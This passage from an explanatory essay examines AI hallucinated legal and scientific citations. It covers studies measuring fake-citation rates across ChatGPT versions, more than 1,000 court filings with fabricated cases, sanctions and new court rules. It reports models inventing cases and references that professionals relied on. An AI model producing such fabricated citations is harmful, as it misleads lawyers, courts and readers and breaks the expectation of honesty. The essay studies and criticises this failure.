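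The view that ChatGPT only exposed more people to failures researchers already knew about is largely right about the models' behavior. The newsletter *The Batch* headlined its report on the launch *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, and most of the behaviors in the table appeared in research first. Researchers could discover failures such as invented references without millions of users.

The opposing view is that the extent of the problem was itself a discovery, as was the fact that professionals relied on the output and kept doing so after bad publicity. The extent was certainly unknown when Schwartz used ChatGPT. A careful lawyer could have learned that it sometimes invented things, but not whether it did so in one legal answer out of a hundred or in most of them. *Large Legal Fictions*, from January 2024, describes its results as the first systematic evidence of legal hallucinations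 in public models.

The problem's persistence is the best evidence for this view, because many people had expected it to fade as models improved and courts punished careless lawyers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether it had faded as models improved. (Henderson had warned of fake facts in 2021.) They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match the case at that reference.

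The share of citations that were fake fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model that newer ones have since replaced. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.001). The documents contained about 11 citations on average. If errors were independent, a document with that many would have a 13 percent chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and 53 percent at the higher one. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

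These models differ in much more than their preference training, so the experiment doesn't show why the rate rose. The experiment also leaves out real cases that don't support the lawyer's point, so it understates the total number of errors.

Liu and colleagues also found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still growing. Their count draws partly on Charlotin's database and has the same limits. Sanctions didn't end the problem, and one federal court wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But the count doesn't show that sanctions have no effect, since there might have been even more fake citations without them.

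The problem also persists outside the courts. Longreads (2026) reports that *Nature* and the screening company Grounded AI found that invented references are increasingly common in scientific studies. Some name co-authors who have published together and give page numbers that fit the journal and date, which makes them much harder to spot than the "Cerling Nonforest Department".

According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), California requires its courts to adopt policies that address hallucinated output, and Texas has proposed requiring people who sign court filings to vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Cyphert argued in 2021 that the existing rules for lawyers were too vague about AI, so the need for clearer rules was foreseeable, but it was much harder to predict how many people would ignore their existing duty to check.

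Part of this was also predictable from the 99 percent argument. If people check less as models improve, a falling error rate won't necessarily reduce the number of errors they act on. The growth in filings is consistent with that prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the number of users also grew.

### Limits of the record

Someone knew about each failure by the date in the table, but laboratories may have known earlier. OpenAI's request for feedback on unknown problems implies that it had a list of known ones, and its launch post may have left some out. Its testers could have seen ChatGPT invent references, or confirm that they were real, without disclosing it. The table can therefore show that a failure was new to the public record, but not that it was new to the company.

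Hindsight can also make early warnings seem more precise than they were. The 2021 reports by the Stanford researchers and by Weidinger and colleagues cover many risks, including discrimination and leaks of private information, and readers can now easily pick out the few sentences that later events confirmed. Henderson and colleagues' warning about "fake facts" and sanctions now seems to describe *Mata v. Avianca*, but in 2021 a lawyer could just as reasonably have taken it to mean that a model might get a date in the client's story wrong.
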